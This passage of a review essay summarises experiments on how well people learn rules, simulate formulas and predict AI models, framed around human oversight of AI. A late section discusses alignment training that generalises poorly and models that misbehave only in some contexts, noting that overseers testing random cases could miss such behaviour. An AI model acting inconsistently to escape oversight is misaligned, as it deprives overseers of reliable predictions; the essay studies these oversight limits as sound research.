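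Larger categories can give the opposite result. In a second experiment, Kurtz used 24 training items with five features. One group learned a "most of the features" rule from clear cases only, each with at least four of the five typical features. This group learned more easily than people learning an "exactly one of two" rule, even though the "most of the features" rule involved more features. With borderline cases included, the result was mixed. People learning the "exactly one of two" rule made more errors while learning but were more likely to master their rule.

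A straight boundary is neither necessary for easy learning nor enough to guarantee it. People seem to do well on a points-based model when most cases are far from the cutoff. Borderline applicants are harder, and decisions about them are also the ones an overseer is most likely to have to check.

### Combining steps

A model may also work through several steps, each changing the input to the next. Zhou, Lake and Williams (2024), in *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines*, tested whether people can learn steps separately and then predict the result of applying them in sequence. In an online game, 117 participants watched cartoon cars pass through three factory machines. Each machine changed one part of a car only if the car met a condition. Participants saw nine cars go through each machine, then had to build the correct outputs themselves. They were right 95.4% of the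 time, including on cars they had not seen and cars that the machine should leave unchanged.

They then predicted the result of two machines in a row, without feedback. The pairs came in four kinds, named after linguists' terms for the order of sound changes. The examples in the table are about car windows.

| Kind of pair | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding: the first step makes the second possible | add a window, then paint the window | 85.8% |
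| Counter-feeding: the enabling step comes too late | try to paint a missing window, then add one | 86.3% |
| Bleeding: the first step prevents the second | remove the window, then try to paint it | 86.3% |
| Counter-bleeding: the preventing step comes too late | paint the window, then remove it | 88.8% |

The differences between the four kinds were not significant, although linguists had proposed that some orders are easier to learn than others. Most mistakes came from applying only one of the two machines or applying both in the wrong order.

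If people made errors on each machine independently, their accuracy on two machines in a row would be 0.954², or about 91%. The actual average was 86.8%, so keeping track of the order seems to have lowered accuracy slightly. The comparison is rough because people had up to three tries, with feedback, at each question about a single machine. Conditions were also favourable, since the examples stayed available throughout and Zhou and colleagues had invited only workers who scored over 90% on a screening survey. Even so, although the experiment did not go beyond two steps, if accuracy kept falling at the same rate with each added step, people would be right only about half the time after ten.

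The participants knew which machines a car would go through and in which order. Working out a whole procedure from only its inputs and final outputs is harder. Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, using 100 rules that turn one list of numbers into another. For example, a rule might remove every repeated number and then reverse the list.

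The number of possible programs grows so quickly with their length that nobody could find such a rule by trying them all. Rule and colleagues' model instead searches through ways of revising a program, so one revision can bring it much closer to a rule that fits. This model matched people's learning better than the alternatives and needed far less search. It also reached the median person's performance with an amount of computation consistent with a cautious estimate of how much thinking people can do in the time. If people learn this way, a procedure's length matters less than whether the examples suggest useful revisions. A long procedure with a visible pattern, such as repeating the input backwards, could be easier to discover than a short one whose outputs give no hint of how it works.

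## How well do people simulate a model whose formula they can see?

Rawshan and colleagues gave people a formula to apply, whereas most of the experiments so far had people work out a rule from examples. They compared two common kinds of formula. One was a decision tree, a flowchart of questions such as "is the alcohol content above 11%?". The other was a list of weights. People multiply each input by its weight, add the results, and answer based on whether the total is above or below zero.

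The inputs were six attributes of a wine or a mushroom. A small neural network sorted the wines by quality and the mushrooms by whether they were edible, but participants saw only the labels "Type 1" and "Type 2", which kept them from relying on what they knew about food. The tree and the weights approximated this network, matching its output in 90% of cases, so a person who applied either one perfectly would score 90%.

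### Seven ways to use a formula

To find out how people use such formulas, Rawshan and colleagues first asked 24 students to think aloud while they worked. The students used seven strategies.

| Task | Formula | Strategy | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Weights | Approximate calculation | Multiplied and added roughly, often using only the largest terms |
| Predict the output | Weights | Feature attribution | Judged by eye which values were high and which way each one pushed the answer |
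| Predict the output | Tree | Traversal | Followed the branches from the top, on screen or in memory |
| Change the output | Weights | Inverse calculation | Divided the distance from zero by one attribute's weight |
| Change the output | Weights | Inverse feature attribution | Moved an influential attribute until the answer seemed likely to flip |
| Change the output | Tree | Threshold crossing | Moved a value past a cutoff, usually at the top or bottom of the tree |
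| Change the output | Either | Availability heuristic | Repeated a change from an earlier case |

For example, one student had a total of 290 and a weight of 90 for a mushroom's height, and worked out that reducing the height by a little over 3 would flip the answer. Nobody used this strategy from memory.

In the main study, 340 people online each made 40 predictions, sometimes with the tree on screen and sometimes from memory, and saw the network's answer after each one. With the tree on screen, they predicted 78.7% of the mushrooms and 74.8% of the wines correctly. From memory, they predicted 63.9% of each correctly, and guessing would give 50%. Assuming the tree's errors and people's errors were unrelated, people applied the tree correctly about 86% of the time on mushrooms and 81% on wines when they could see it, and about 67% of the time from memory.

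People who had been given weights did not do significantly worse when they had to work from memory. On wine they scored 72.3% from memory, clearly better than the people who had to recall a tree. On mushrooms their accuracy had less room to fall, because it was only 65.6% even with the weights in front of them. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree worked better on mushrooms because the relationships in that data were less linear and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

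To recall a tree, people must remember an attribute, a cutoff and a direction at every step, and a mistake near the top leads down the wrong branch. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the cutoff was 0.72. Someone who has forgotten the network's exact weights can still do fairly well by remembering that alcohol counts towards one type and vinegar taint towards the other. But the study had no group that saw only the network's answers, so some of the accuracy "from memory" may come from 40 rounds of feedback rather than from remembering the formula.

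The same people then tried, without feedback, to change the network's output in 40 further cases by moving one attribute as little as possible. On wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with a tree. On mushrooms, the kind of formula made no significant difference. These success rates are much lower than those for prediction, but the gap exaggerates how much harder the task is, because guessing between two answers is right 50% of the time, while a random change to a random attribute has no such baseline.

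### A model of the person

Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer model of the participants, called CoXAM, to explain these results. Its first part is a theory of memory. Each weight or cutoff has an activation

A = ln(Σⱼ tⱼ^(−0.5)) − m + noise

where tⱼ is the time since the person's jth use of it, and m counts the ways in which it fails to match what the person is trying to recall. The person remembers it only if A exceeds a threshold. Leaving out m and the noise, a cutoff that someone used 4 and 16 seconds ago has an activation of ln(0.5 + 0.25), or about −0.3. One that they used once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of about −2.3.

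A second part turns the formula into a choice. For weights w and inputs x, the strength of the evidence is |Σwx| / Σ|wx|. If the terms wx are 5, −1 and −1, the strength is 3/7, or 0.43. If they are 5 and −4, it is 1/9, or 0.11, so the simulated person is slower and makes more mistakes.

The third part chooses a strategy by comparing V = U − γT, where U is the chance of success, T is the expected time in seconds and γ is how much chance of success the person would give up to save a second. In the simulations on wine with the formula on screen, feature attribution was right 75.5% of the time and took 11.2 seconds, while following the tree was right 72.1% of the time and took 8.7 seconds. A person who can see both formulas should therefore follow the tree if they would give up more than about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy to save a second. This may be why the simulated people preferred the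 tree when both kinds of formula were available, even on wine.

CoXAM reproduced participants' average accuracy at predicting the output across 12 conditions with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points, and their success at changing the output with a typical error of 5.5 points. Rawshan and colleagues had fitted CoXAM to each participant's answers, so the match is weak evidence that it could predict how new people would do with a new formula.

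Its account of the failures is still useful. It attributes about 43% of the changes attempted by people with trees to repeating an earlier change, which worked only 21% to 33% of the time. It also suggests that the people were not entirely to blame, because a change just large enough to flip the surrogate tree's answer is often too small to flip the network's. When simulated people moved a wine past a cutoff they could see, they flipped the tree's answer 61.3% of the time but the network's only 33.2% of the time.

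### Why larger formulas made no difference

Half the participants had a small formula, either a tree two questions deep or a set of three weights. The others had a larger one, either a tree three questions deep or a set of six weights. The formula's size had no significant effect on accuracy in either task.

This would be good news for overseers if it held more widely, but the range of model sizes was narrow. The larger tree required only one more comparison per prediction. People with six weights could ignore the smaller ones, and the tutorial suggested focusing on the attributes with large contributions as a shortcut. Many people do this anyway. In *CoAX*, a companion study of explanations that rate each attribute's importance, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) found that students who saw five attributes focused on fewer. Some got confused and ignored the explanation altogether.

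The sample also favoured people who could understand the display. Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people, nearly half of everyone they tested, for failing questions about how to read it. A bank that assigns its existing staff to review a model may not be able to exclude half of them. The remaining 340 participants were split across 12 combinations of dataset, formula and size, or about 28 people in each, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

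### What slows people down and what causes errors

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* covered a wider range of calculations. Each of its 1,000 participants worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum that a final step converts into yes or no) and a neural network with three hidden units. Worksheets broke the regression and the network down into simple arithmetic. Participants then predicted each model's answer after a small change to one input. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. The table shows the share of correct answers among the 930 people who passed an addition check and said they had really tried.

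| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

On the changed inputs, accuracy with the network was not significantly better than guessing. The regression result is more surprising, because the regression model had at most five inputs. More than a third of people got the answer wrong, even though it took only a few multiplications, an addition and a conversion, which they could do with a calculator. Some may have misunderstood the task, but a reviewer could also misunderstand a formula.

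The study also counted the operations a computer performs to get each answer. Reaching an answer five questions down a tree took 17 operations, and ten questions down took 32. People became less accurate on trees as the count rose. Accuracy on the other two models showed no clear trend, perhaps because their counts varied less. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which suggests that they struggle above about 100 operations. But no tree or regression in the study required that many, so the problem could be the length of the calculation or something else about networks.

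Counting operations treats every step as equally hard. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked which kinds of complexity matter most in decision sets, which are lists of separate if-then rules. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could use outside knowledge. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), the longer report on these experiments, shows how many seconds each kind of complexity added to the time people took to answer correctly.

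| Change | Foods | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the relevant inputs | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The effect of repetition was not statistically significant. An intermediate concept is a combination of inputs that a person must evaluate before using the main rules. For example, a bank might define a "stable applicant" as someone with a steady job and no late payments. Increasing the number of these concepts from one to five added about 24 seconds, while increasing the number of rules from two to ten added about 9 seconds.

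People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept was named and defined separately than when it was written out wherever it applied. Each question concerned a different alien, so people had to look up new definitions every time. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that people cope with complexity by merging several variables into one. A loan reviewer who uses the same definition of "stable applicant" every day would soon memorize it, and might well benefit from the name.

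None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. The instructions prioritized accuracy over speed, and people apparently took longer instead of making more mistakes. The analysis included only 367 of the 900 people recruited, because the rest failed practice questions or, in six cases, took more than five minutes on a single answer. The result therefore applies to capable people without a deadline. People with a queue of applications to process could make more mistakes if they don't take the extra time.

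The type of question had a larger effect than most changes to the rules. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether changing an input would make a recommendation right or wrong than to make a recommendation themselves, and in most of the experiments these decisions were also less accurate.

### Simulatable at what size, and for what task?

Results conflict on which type of model people simulate better. People did better with decision trees than with weighted sums when they had to do exact arithmetic on a worksheet, but better with weights when they predicted wine types from memory. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, people predicted an automated agent's decisions more accurately from tree diagrams than from written descriptions. So whether people can simulate a decision tree or a linear model depends on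 the task as well as on the model's size, which Lipton warned about.

Researchers still argue from a model's structure that people can simulate it. *Literati* (2026) introduces a method for training trees in which each question can apply a flexible function to one input instead of a single cutoff. The paper argues that a person can still trace a decision by hand because each function uses only one input and can be drawn as a graph. It also argues that the trees are easier to reproduce because they need fewer questions. That is plausible, but the experiments with aliens suggest that a few complicated steps can take longer than many simple ones. Someone would have to time people on both kinds of tree to find out which is easier.

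### Readable parts, unreadable wholes

Some models consist of short rules that anyone can read. RuleFit, for instance, extracts if-then rules from a collection of trees, gives each a weight, and adds up the weights of all the rules that apply to a case. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, examined what happens when these rules overlap. Two of the rules that RuleFit learned from data on crabs were:

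- if index ≤ 23.5, FL ≤ 17.3 and BD ≤ 11.45, add −1.23
- if index ≤ 26, FL ≤ 17.75 and BD ≤ 11.3, add +0.17

FL and BD are body measurements. Each rule applied to 38 crabs in the training data, and 36 crabs satisfied both. A crab with an index of 20, an FL of 17 and a BD of 11 satisfies both rules, which together contribute −1.06. If its index rises to 25, the first rule no longer applies and the contribution becomes +0.17. Someone who read only the second rule would think that small values raise the total, but for most of the crabs that rule covers, the two rules together lower it.

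The same model had seven rules about FL and the index alone, many of them nested inside one another. Across five datasets, the average number of rules that applied to a new case ranged from 7 to 19, and 35 applied to one case.

A patient reviewer could still predict the output by checking the rules one at a time and keeping a running total. Counterfactual questions are harder to answer, because changing one input may switch several rules on or off. And if an applicant asks how their income affected the decision, the reviewer can't answer by pointing to a single rule.

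Krishnamoorthy also counted the conditions a reviewer would have to read to check a whole model. For heart disease data, a standard ensemble of trees had 1,247 conditions. For breast cancer data with 30 inputs, there were more than 12,000 in a model built from curves of one or two inputs each, a type people often call interpretable.

These comparisons come from a paper that proposes a competing method. Its examples of overlapping rules come from a single split of each dataset, so they show what can happen but not how often. Krishnamoorthy's method allows each input to appear in only one tree. It needs about 75 conditions for the heart data, but across 12 datasets it was significantly less accurate than the standard ensemble and the model built from curves. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that counting conditions does not measure human effort, and that only studies with experts could show whether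 reviewers save time or make better decisions.

### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

Even a formula that people can simulate well may not help them notice when the model is wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that a forward simulation test measures how well people can predict a model, which is only one part of understanding it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how well the same people predicted a model and corrected its mistakes, in four experiments with 3,800 participants.

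In the first experiment, 1,250 people priced apartments in New York City. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Four groups had the help of a linear model, which used either all eight facts or only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some of these people saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for all the ordinary apartments, so any difference between the first four groups on those apartments had to come from how the experiment presented the model.

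After ten training examples, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 new apartments. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-fact model's weights guessed its predictions most accurately. People who saw the eight-fact model's weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. The two groups that saw weights both had a linear model and differed only in the number of facts the model used. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned the comparison that put the eight-weight group last, but they found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US average.

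The experiment used the last two apartments to test whether people would notice a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights were also further from the actual selling price. People with no model came closest to that price, although the model had helped people price ordinary apartments.

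People who could not see the weights apparently assumed that the model would take the odd layout into account, so they guessed that its prediction would be lower than it was. Their guesses simulated the model badly but were closer to a sensible price. People who simulated the model well had just written down an inflated price, which may have influenced their own estimate.

In the third experiment, 1,000 participants priced all 12 apartments before they knew that a model existed, and revised their estimates afterwards. Seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Pricing the apartments first may have made them look at each one more carefully, or given them a better starting point.

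In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-fact model without guessing its predictions first, so no inflated guess of their own could influence them. Those who saw the weights still corrected the model less than those who didn't on two apartments with unusual combinations of bedrooms and bathrooms. People corrected the model more when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination and asked them to take it into account. With that message, seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

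Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues blame information overload, in which people who are busy with the numbers overlook the apartment itself. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since two weights are not much information. A visible calculation may simply make a price look justified. The red message would help under either explanation, because it described what was odd and what to do about it.

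In a pilot study, people who had seen the model's two weights unexpectedly began to make estimates closer to its predictions, even before seeing those predictions, presumably because they had started to use its formula themselves. A loan reviewer who has learned a bank's scoring formula thoroughly may likewise start to judge applicants by it, which is a further risk because the reviewer would then have no independent opinion to compare with the model's.

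A visible formula still helps someone looking for mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the model's weights, noticed that it would add far too much to the price for extra bathrooms, and designed their test apartments around this flaw. They were trying to make the model fail and had time to study it, whereas their participants had to price one apartment after another.

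## Can people predict a complex system without knowing its formula?

Few AI models have a short formula, but an overseer may still be able to predict a model's outputs if both use the same concept. For example, if a model rates loan applications by how clearly the applicants write, a reviewer can judge the writing and reach similar ratings without knowing how the model calculates them.

Popowski and colleagues tested when people can predict a complex system without knowing its formula. They built 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts and assigned each of 1,250 people in the United States to one of them. The posts were all about politics, and participants saw each post's text, date and number of likes, views, replies and retweets.

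Participants first spent at least a minute studying a feed, with posts their algorithm ranked very high at the top and posts it ranked very low at the bottom. Nobody told them how the algorithm worked. They then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher. They got feedback on ten practice pairs but not on the 30 test pairs. Afterwards they described in their own words what they thought the algorithm did.

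### Three conditions

To predict a system, a person has to notice what it responds to, form a mental model of it, and apply that model to new cases. Popowski and colleagues propose one condition for each step.

An algorithm is "available" if its concept comes to mind easily when people see the output. A feed algorithm that uses likes is available, because every post displays them and people expect a feed to depend on them. An algorithm is "compact" if people can think of what it does as a single unit. This depends on what they already know. For example, a doctor may see one disorder where a patient sees a list of symptoms. An algorithm is "aligned", which here does not refer to human values, if it applies the concept as the person would. An inaccurate detector of rude posts is not aligned, and a detector of funny posts may be aligned for one person but not for another.

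The theory is that people can predict an algorithm, however complex, if and only if it meets all three conditions. Five of the algorithms met all three. The table gives some examples.

| Algorithm | Posts it ranks highest | Condition it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | those with the most likes | none |
| Writing quality | those that a language model, GPT-4o, rates as well written | none |
| Commas | those in which commas make up the largest share of the punctuation | available |
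| Split quality | well-written posts if they have more than the median number of likes, badly written ones otherwise | compact |
| Noisy likes | those with the most likes, after some random swaps | aligned |

People were right 85% of the time on the algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time on the others, where guessing would give 50%. The lowest average for an algorithm that met all three conditions (79.6%) was above the highest average for one that didn't (61.6%).

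Meeting only one or two of the three conditions hardly helped. Based on the coefficients of Popowski and colleagues' regression, a typical participant would be right about 89% of the time with all three conditions met, and about 48% to 58% of the time with any other combination. This is a three-way interaction, in the sense used earlier for rules with several inputs.

Algorithms that needed fewer calculations were not necessarily easier to predict. The share of commas in a post is simple to calculate, but people predicted the algorithm that used it little better than chance. They correctly predicted GPT-4o's quality ratings, which take far more calculation, about 80% of the time or more.

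### Finding the rule

Popowski and colleagues rated how closely each person's description matched the real algorithm. People whose descriptions matched completely were right on 97.5% of the test pairs. Those with a strong but incomplete match scored 90%, and those whose descriptions were entirely wrong averaged 55%. But only 133 of the 1,250 people had a strong or complete match, and 125 of them were among the roughly 250 people assigned to the algorithms that met all three conditions. That is about half of this group, although the paper reports 61%.

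People who found the rule rarely had trouble applying it, so finding it was the main obstacle. This may not hold for harder rules. Likes was the only algorithm that most people identified, and it is easy to see which of two posts has more likes. With Rawshan and colleagues' decision trees, people made many mistakes even when the rule was on the screen.

People who didn't find the rule usually relied on their expectations about social media. When an algorithm ignored likes, views and other signs of engagement, 44% of participants still thought it used them. More than 50 people began with a simple theory and added features after getting practice questions wrong. Many ended up with a list of features, such as views, retweets, date and whether the post was about Trump, but couldn't say how they combined.

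A list like this is hard to refute, because some combination of its features will fit almost any ranking. A loan reviewer's explanation that a model decides by "income, debt and history" may be hard to refute for the same reason. A tester could check by asking the reviewer which of two specific applicants the model would prefer, and why.

### Wrong theories that predict well

The group averaged 85%, and half of its members found the rule. If that half averaged between 90% and 97.5%, the rest must have averaged roughly 73% to 80%. They could do this without finding the rule because many features of the posts were correlated.

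In an experiment by Popowski and colleagues, 8% of participants scored at least 80% with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. One put the post with fewer words first and scored 87%, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two others scored almost perfectly on an algorithm that counted first-person pronouns. They ranked posts lower if they were 15, 16 or 17 days old. Ranking the posts by replies, retweets or views also gave the same order as ranking them by likes for every pair the researchers compared.

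Someone who always put the less toxic post first would have agreed with GPT-4o's ranking of writing quality 85% of the time, and unusually few people described the quality rule completely. Many participants may therefore have predicted the ratings using a different concept, such as politeness. The result still shows that people can predict a language model's ratings, but it is weaker evidence that they did so by sharing its concept of writing quality.

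An earlier version of the experiment included an algorithm that divided likes by views. People predicted its output better than the theory implied they could, because many of them used unrelated theories of their own that happened to agree with the ratio. In a follow-up study, Popowski and colleagues chose posts for which those theories no longer worked, and accuracy fell.

An overseer can't count on correlations lasting. Suppose a loan model penalises short credit histories, but a reviewer believes it penalises youth. The reviewer will predict the model's decisions well until the bank starts lending to recent immigrants, many of whom are middle-aged and have short credit histories. A test on typical applicants would not reveal the mistake, so the tester would have to include older people with short histories and young people with long ones.

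### How well does the theory hold up?

The theory's main weakness is that Popowski and colleagues decided for themselves which conditions each algorithm met, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they counted "achievement" as available because people often discuss how social media rewards users for sharing successes, but they counted references to time as unavailable. They suggest more objective measures for future work, such as asking people to list what a feed might depend on and counting how often they name the real feature.

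The researchers registered their hypothesis in advance. However, all five algorithms that met the conditions had already appeared in the earlier version, in which people also predicted such algorithms better than the rest. The larger experiment therefore added many examples of algorithms that people can't predict, but none that they can.

Ten of the 20 algorithms that missed a condition were not aligned, five of them because of random noise. Noise limits anyone's score. If it reversed the order of one pair in five, a person who knew the rule would be right only 80% of the time. Noise also makes the rule harder to find. One participant guessed, essentially correctly, that the feed ranked news above opinion, but dropped the idea because the noise kept producing counterexamples. The other ten algorithms, which were aligned but not available or not compact, are better evidence because a person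 who knew the rule could have predicted them almost perfectly.

The test pairs were also easy. Each contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, so the 85% is weak evidence of how people would do on close calls, such as a loan reviewer's borderline applicants. People had only two answers to choose from. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had 86 people predict an AI player's next move on a 36-square board, where a random guess on an empty board is right less than 3% of the time. They argue that scoring these predictions only as right or wrong hides differences in understanding, and propose giving partial credit based on how highly the AI player rated the move the person picked.

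The results may also understate how well people can predict a feed, because participants had about 20 minutes and worked alone, whereas real users watch a feed for months and exchange theories about it. The experiment covered only political posts, so it didn't test whether the same three conditions matter for loans or medical advice.

### Predicting where a system will fail

An overseer often also needs to predict whether an AI system will be right. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes a user's mental model of a system's reliability as a function m: x → {T, F}, where m(x) is T if the user trusts the system to get input x right and F otherwise. The paper reports that such mental models can greatly improve how well a person and an AI system perform together.

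A system's error boundary separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. Learning this boundary amounts to learning to sort cases into two categories, so the experiments on category learning suggest which boundaries people will learn. For example, people should easily learn that a system is wrong about self-employed applicants. A boundary that depends on several facts together should be much harder to learn, and people could learn scattered errors only by memorising them.

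A better model can therefore make an overseer's final decisions less accurate. Suppose a model is right about 80% of applicants, and a reviewer has learned to check the other 20% and always corrects them. An update then raises the model's accuracy to 90%, but half of its remaining errors are among applicants the reviewer no longer checks. The accuracy of the final decisions falls from 100% to 95%. Bansal and colleagues' paper is about how to update a system without upsetting what its users have learned to expect.

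Language models make the boundary harder to learn because people use them for many different tasks. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the example of a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees it do arithmetic might trust it with all three. If the user asks equal numbers of questions about each, the model will be right two-thirds of the time, while a weaker model that the user trusts only with arithmetic will be right on every question the user asks it.

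Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise. They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. This gave 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds, but when they did, the changes were fairly consistent. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT, a small language model, correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. It also predicted that wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change people's beliefs (46% versus 32%).

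Vafa and colleagues then measured how well people's expectations fitted eight language models. The score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They averaged this over many questions and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1. With α = 1, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. With α = 99, which represents a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 scored lowest.

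They concluded that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse because people become overconfident in them. The evidence is thin. With α = 99, GPT-4 scored 0.379, and the top score was 0.392, from the much weaker Alpaca. At that setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people trusted a model on questions it got wrong. The scores imply that people gave both models, on average, a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, with a difference of only one or two points between the models. These beliefs were also BERT's estimates of what people would think, for 500 sampled pairs of questions.

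The individual failures are more convincing because they involve beliefs that people reported. After seeing a correct answer to an economics problem, people became more confident that the model would get basic arithmetic right. Llama-2 70B solved the economics problem but failed the arithmetic. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football match but failed on an almost identical question.

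All eight models are well out of date, and today's models would answer many of these questions correctly. People's overconfidence may be more persistent. In Hong and Roth's 2026 study, people became much more confident after reading a language model's explanations, but hardly more accurate.

### Behaviour that changes with the context

People who generalise from one answer to another assume that a model behaves consistently, but training may not make it consistent. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change the model's behaviour only in narrow contexts. But *Teaching Claude Why*, a 2026 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, found that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misbehaviour on a test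 of fictional dilemmas.

Nobody has tested how well people predict a model that training changed only in some contexts, so the implications for overseers are inferred. Such a model resembles the split quality algorithm, which preferred good writing in popular posts and bad writing in the rest. People scored below 60% on it, even though good writing and likes are both familiar ideas. As with an "exactly one of two" rule, it helps little to know only whether a post is well written or only whether it is popular. Similarly, "this model is honest" will be a poor guide to a model that is honest only in some contexts.

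An overseer might be able to handle different contexts if they were obvious. In the fire experiments described earlier, people learned a different relationship for each kind of fire when each fire was labeled with its kind. But a language model's conversations have no labels showing whether they resemble its training.

The model is more dangerous than the algorithm because people can misunderstand it without noticing. People who got half their practice questions wrong on split quality could tell that they hadn't understood it. But if a model behaves unusually in only 5% of cases, an overseer who expects it to be consistent will predict it correctly 95% of the time and miss only the unusual cases, which are the ones that matter. A random test of 30 cases, the number Popowski and colleagues used, would have about a 21% chance of including no unusual cases.

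## Do practice, expertise, diagrams and tools widen what people can learn?

Most people in these experiments were new to the task and spent less than an hour on it. A real overseer may have months of practice, long experience in the field, and software that plots a model's outputs or runs its code. A graph is the easiest of these advantages to provide, and there is fairly good evidence that it helps.

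### Seeing all the examples at once

In the standard function-learning experiment, people see one example at a time and have to remember the others. A scatterplot shows all the examples at once. In *Can humans perform mental regression on a graph?*, Ciccione and Dehaene (2021) showed adults scatterplots for as little as a tenth of a second. Even then, the adults could accurately judge whether the dots rose or fell, fit a line to them, and extrapolate beyond them, for curves as well as straight lines.

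*La perception des tendances et des courbes* (Dehaene, 2025) reports a test in which people extrapolated straight lines, lines with a bend, quadratics and waves. All had the same slope at the right-hand edge, so someone who continued in a straight line from there would have given the same answer every time. People instead adapted their answers to the type of curve, although the answers varied more as the distance from the data grew. The linear bias is evidently weaker when people can see the whole curve.

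Reading a trend doesn't seem to require much schooling. In *Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2023) tested 3,943 adults online and found a correlation of .22 between sensitivity to trends and mathematical education, which therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in sensitivity. In *Mécanismes cérébraux de la correspondance entre le nombre et l’espace*, Dehaene (2025) describes an experiment in which some baboons learned to judge scatterplots as well as people do.

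*Data Availability and Function Extrapolation* (León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas, 2018) tested whether graphs help because they are pictures or because they save people from having to remember. Its 322 participants saw 40 examples of a straight line, a quadratic or a wave, and then made 40 extrapolations. One group saw a scatterplot on which every dot stayed visible, another saw the same dots but each vanished once the participant had entered it, and a third saw bars like those in DeLosh's experiment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.10 when the dots stayed and 0.19 in each of the other two groups. Vanishing dots were no better than bars, so the benefit came from not having to remember. Waves were the hardest and straight lines the easiest in every group.

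Said and Fischer, however, found no benefit from keeping earlier values on the screen as numbers. People can see the shape of a set of dots at a glance, but they have to compare numbers in a list one by one. A reviewer may therefore learn less from a spreadsheet of a model's past decisions than from a graph of them.

### What people still misread on a graph

People see trends as steeper than they are. The usual statistical method, least squares, minimises the squared vertical distances from the dots to the line. Ciccione and Dehaene found that people's lines are closer to those of Deming regression, which uses the shortest distance from each dot to the line, in whatever direction that is. If the inputs have variance u, the outputs have variance v, and their covariance is c, the two slopes are

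least squares: c / u

Deming: [v − u + √((v − u)² + 4c²)] / 2c

Suppose the true slope is 1, the inputs have a variance of 1, and the outputs have random error with a variance of 0.25. Then v = 1.25 and c = 1. Least squares gives the correct slope of 1, but Deming regression gives 1.13. If the error variance is 1, Deming regression gives 1.62. Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2023), in *Eye Fitting Straight Lines in the Modern Era*, found the same bias toward steeper slopes when people drew lines through dots, especially in noisier data.

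A graph of an AI model's output against one input can look noisy even if the model involves no chance, because the graph leaves out the other inputs. Two loan applicants with the same income may get different interest rates because one has paid late. A reviewer who plots rates against income will tend to overestimate how much income matters.

Unusual cases also distort the trend people see in data. Ciccione et al. (2022) showed people 18 dots, up to four of which came from a different line. People who didn't know about these outliers gave them as much weight as the other dots. Those who knew about the outliers and tried to ignore them were still influenced by them, but less. Dehaene adds that people could start to discount a dot only when it was about 2.4 standard deviations from the main line. If a loan model treats a small group of applicants differently, the reviewer may miss the group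 and also misjudge the rule for everyone else.

Noise also explains much of the trouble people have with exponential growth. Dehaene reports that people extrapolate exponential curves well when the dots lie exactly on the curve, but seem to mistake the curve for a quadratic when the dots are noisy. He recommends drawing the best-fitting curve on top of the data.

The most serious limit for an overseer is that a scatterplot shows only one input, so separate graphs can completely hide an "exactly one of two" rule. Drawing two lines on one graph can reveal this kind of interaction. Dehaene cites the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn's suggestion that experienced readers learn to recognise crossed lines as a sign of an interaction. But this works for only a few inputs, as Halford's study of bar graphs showed.

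### Beliefs that survive practice

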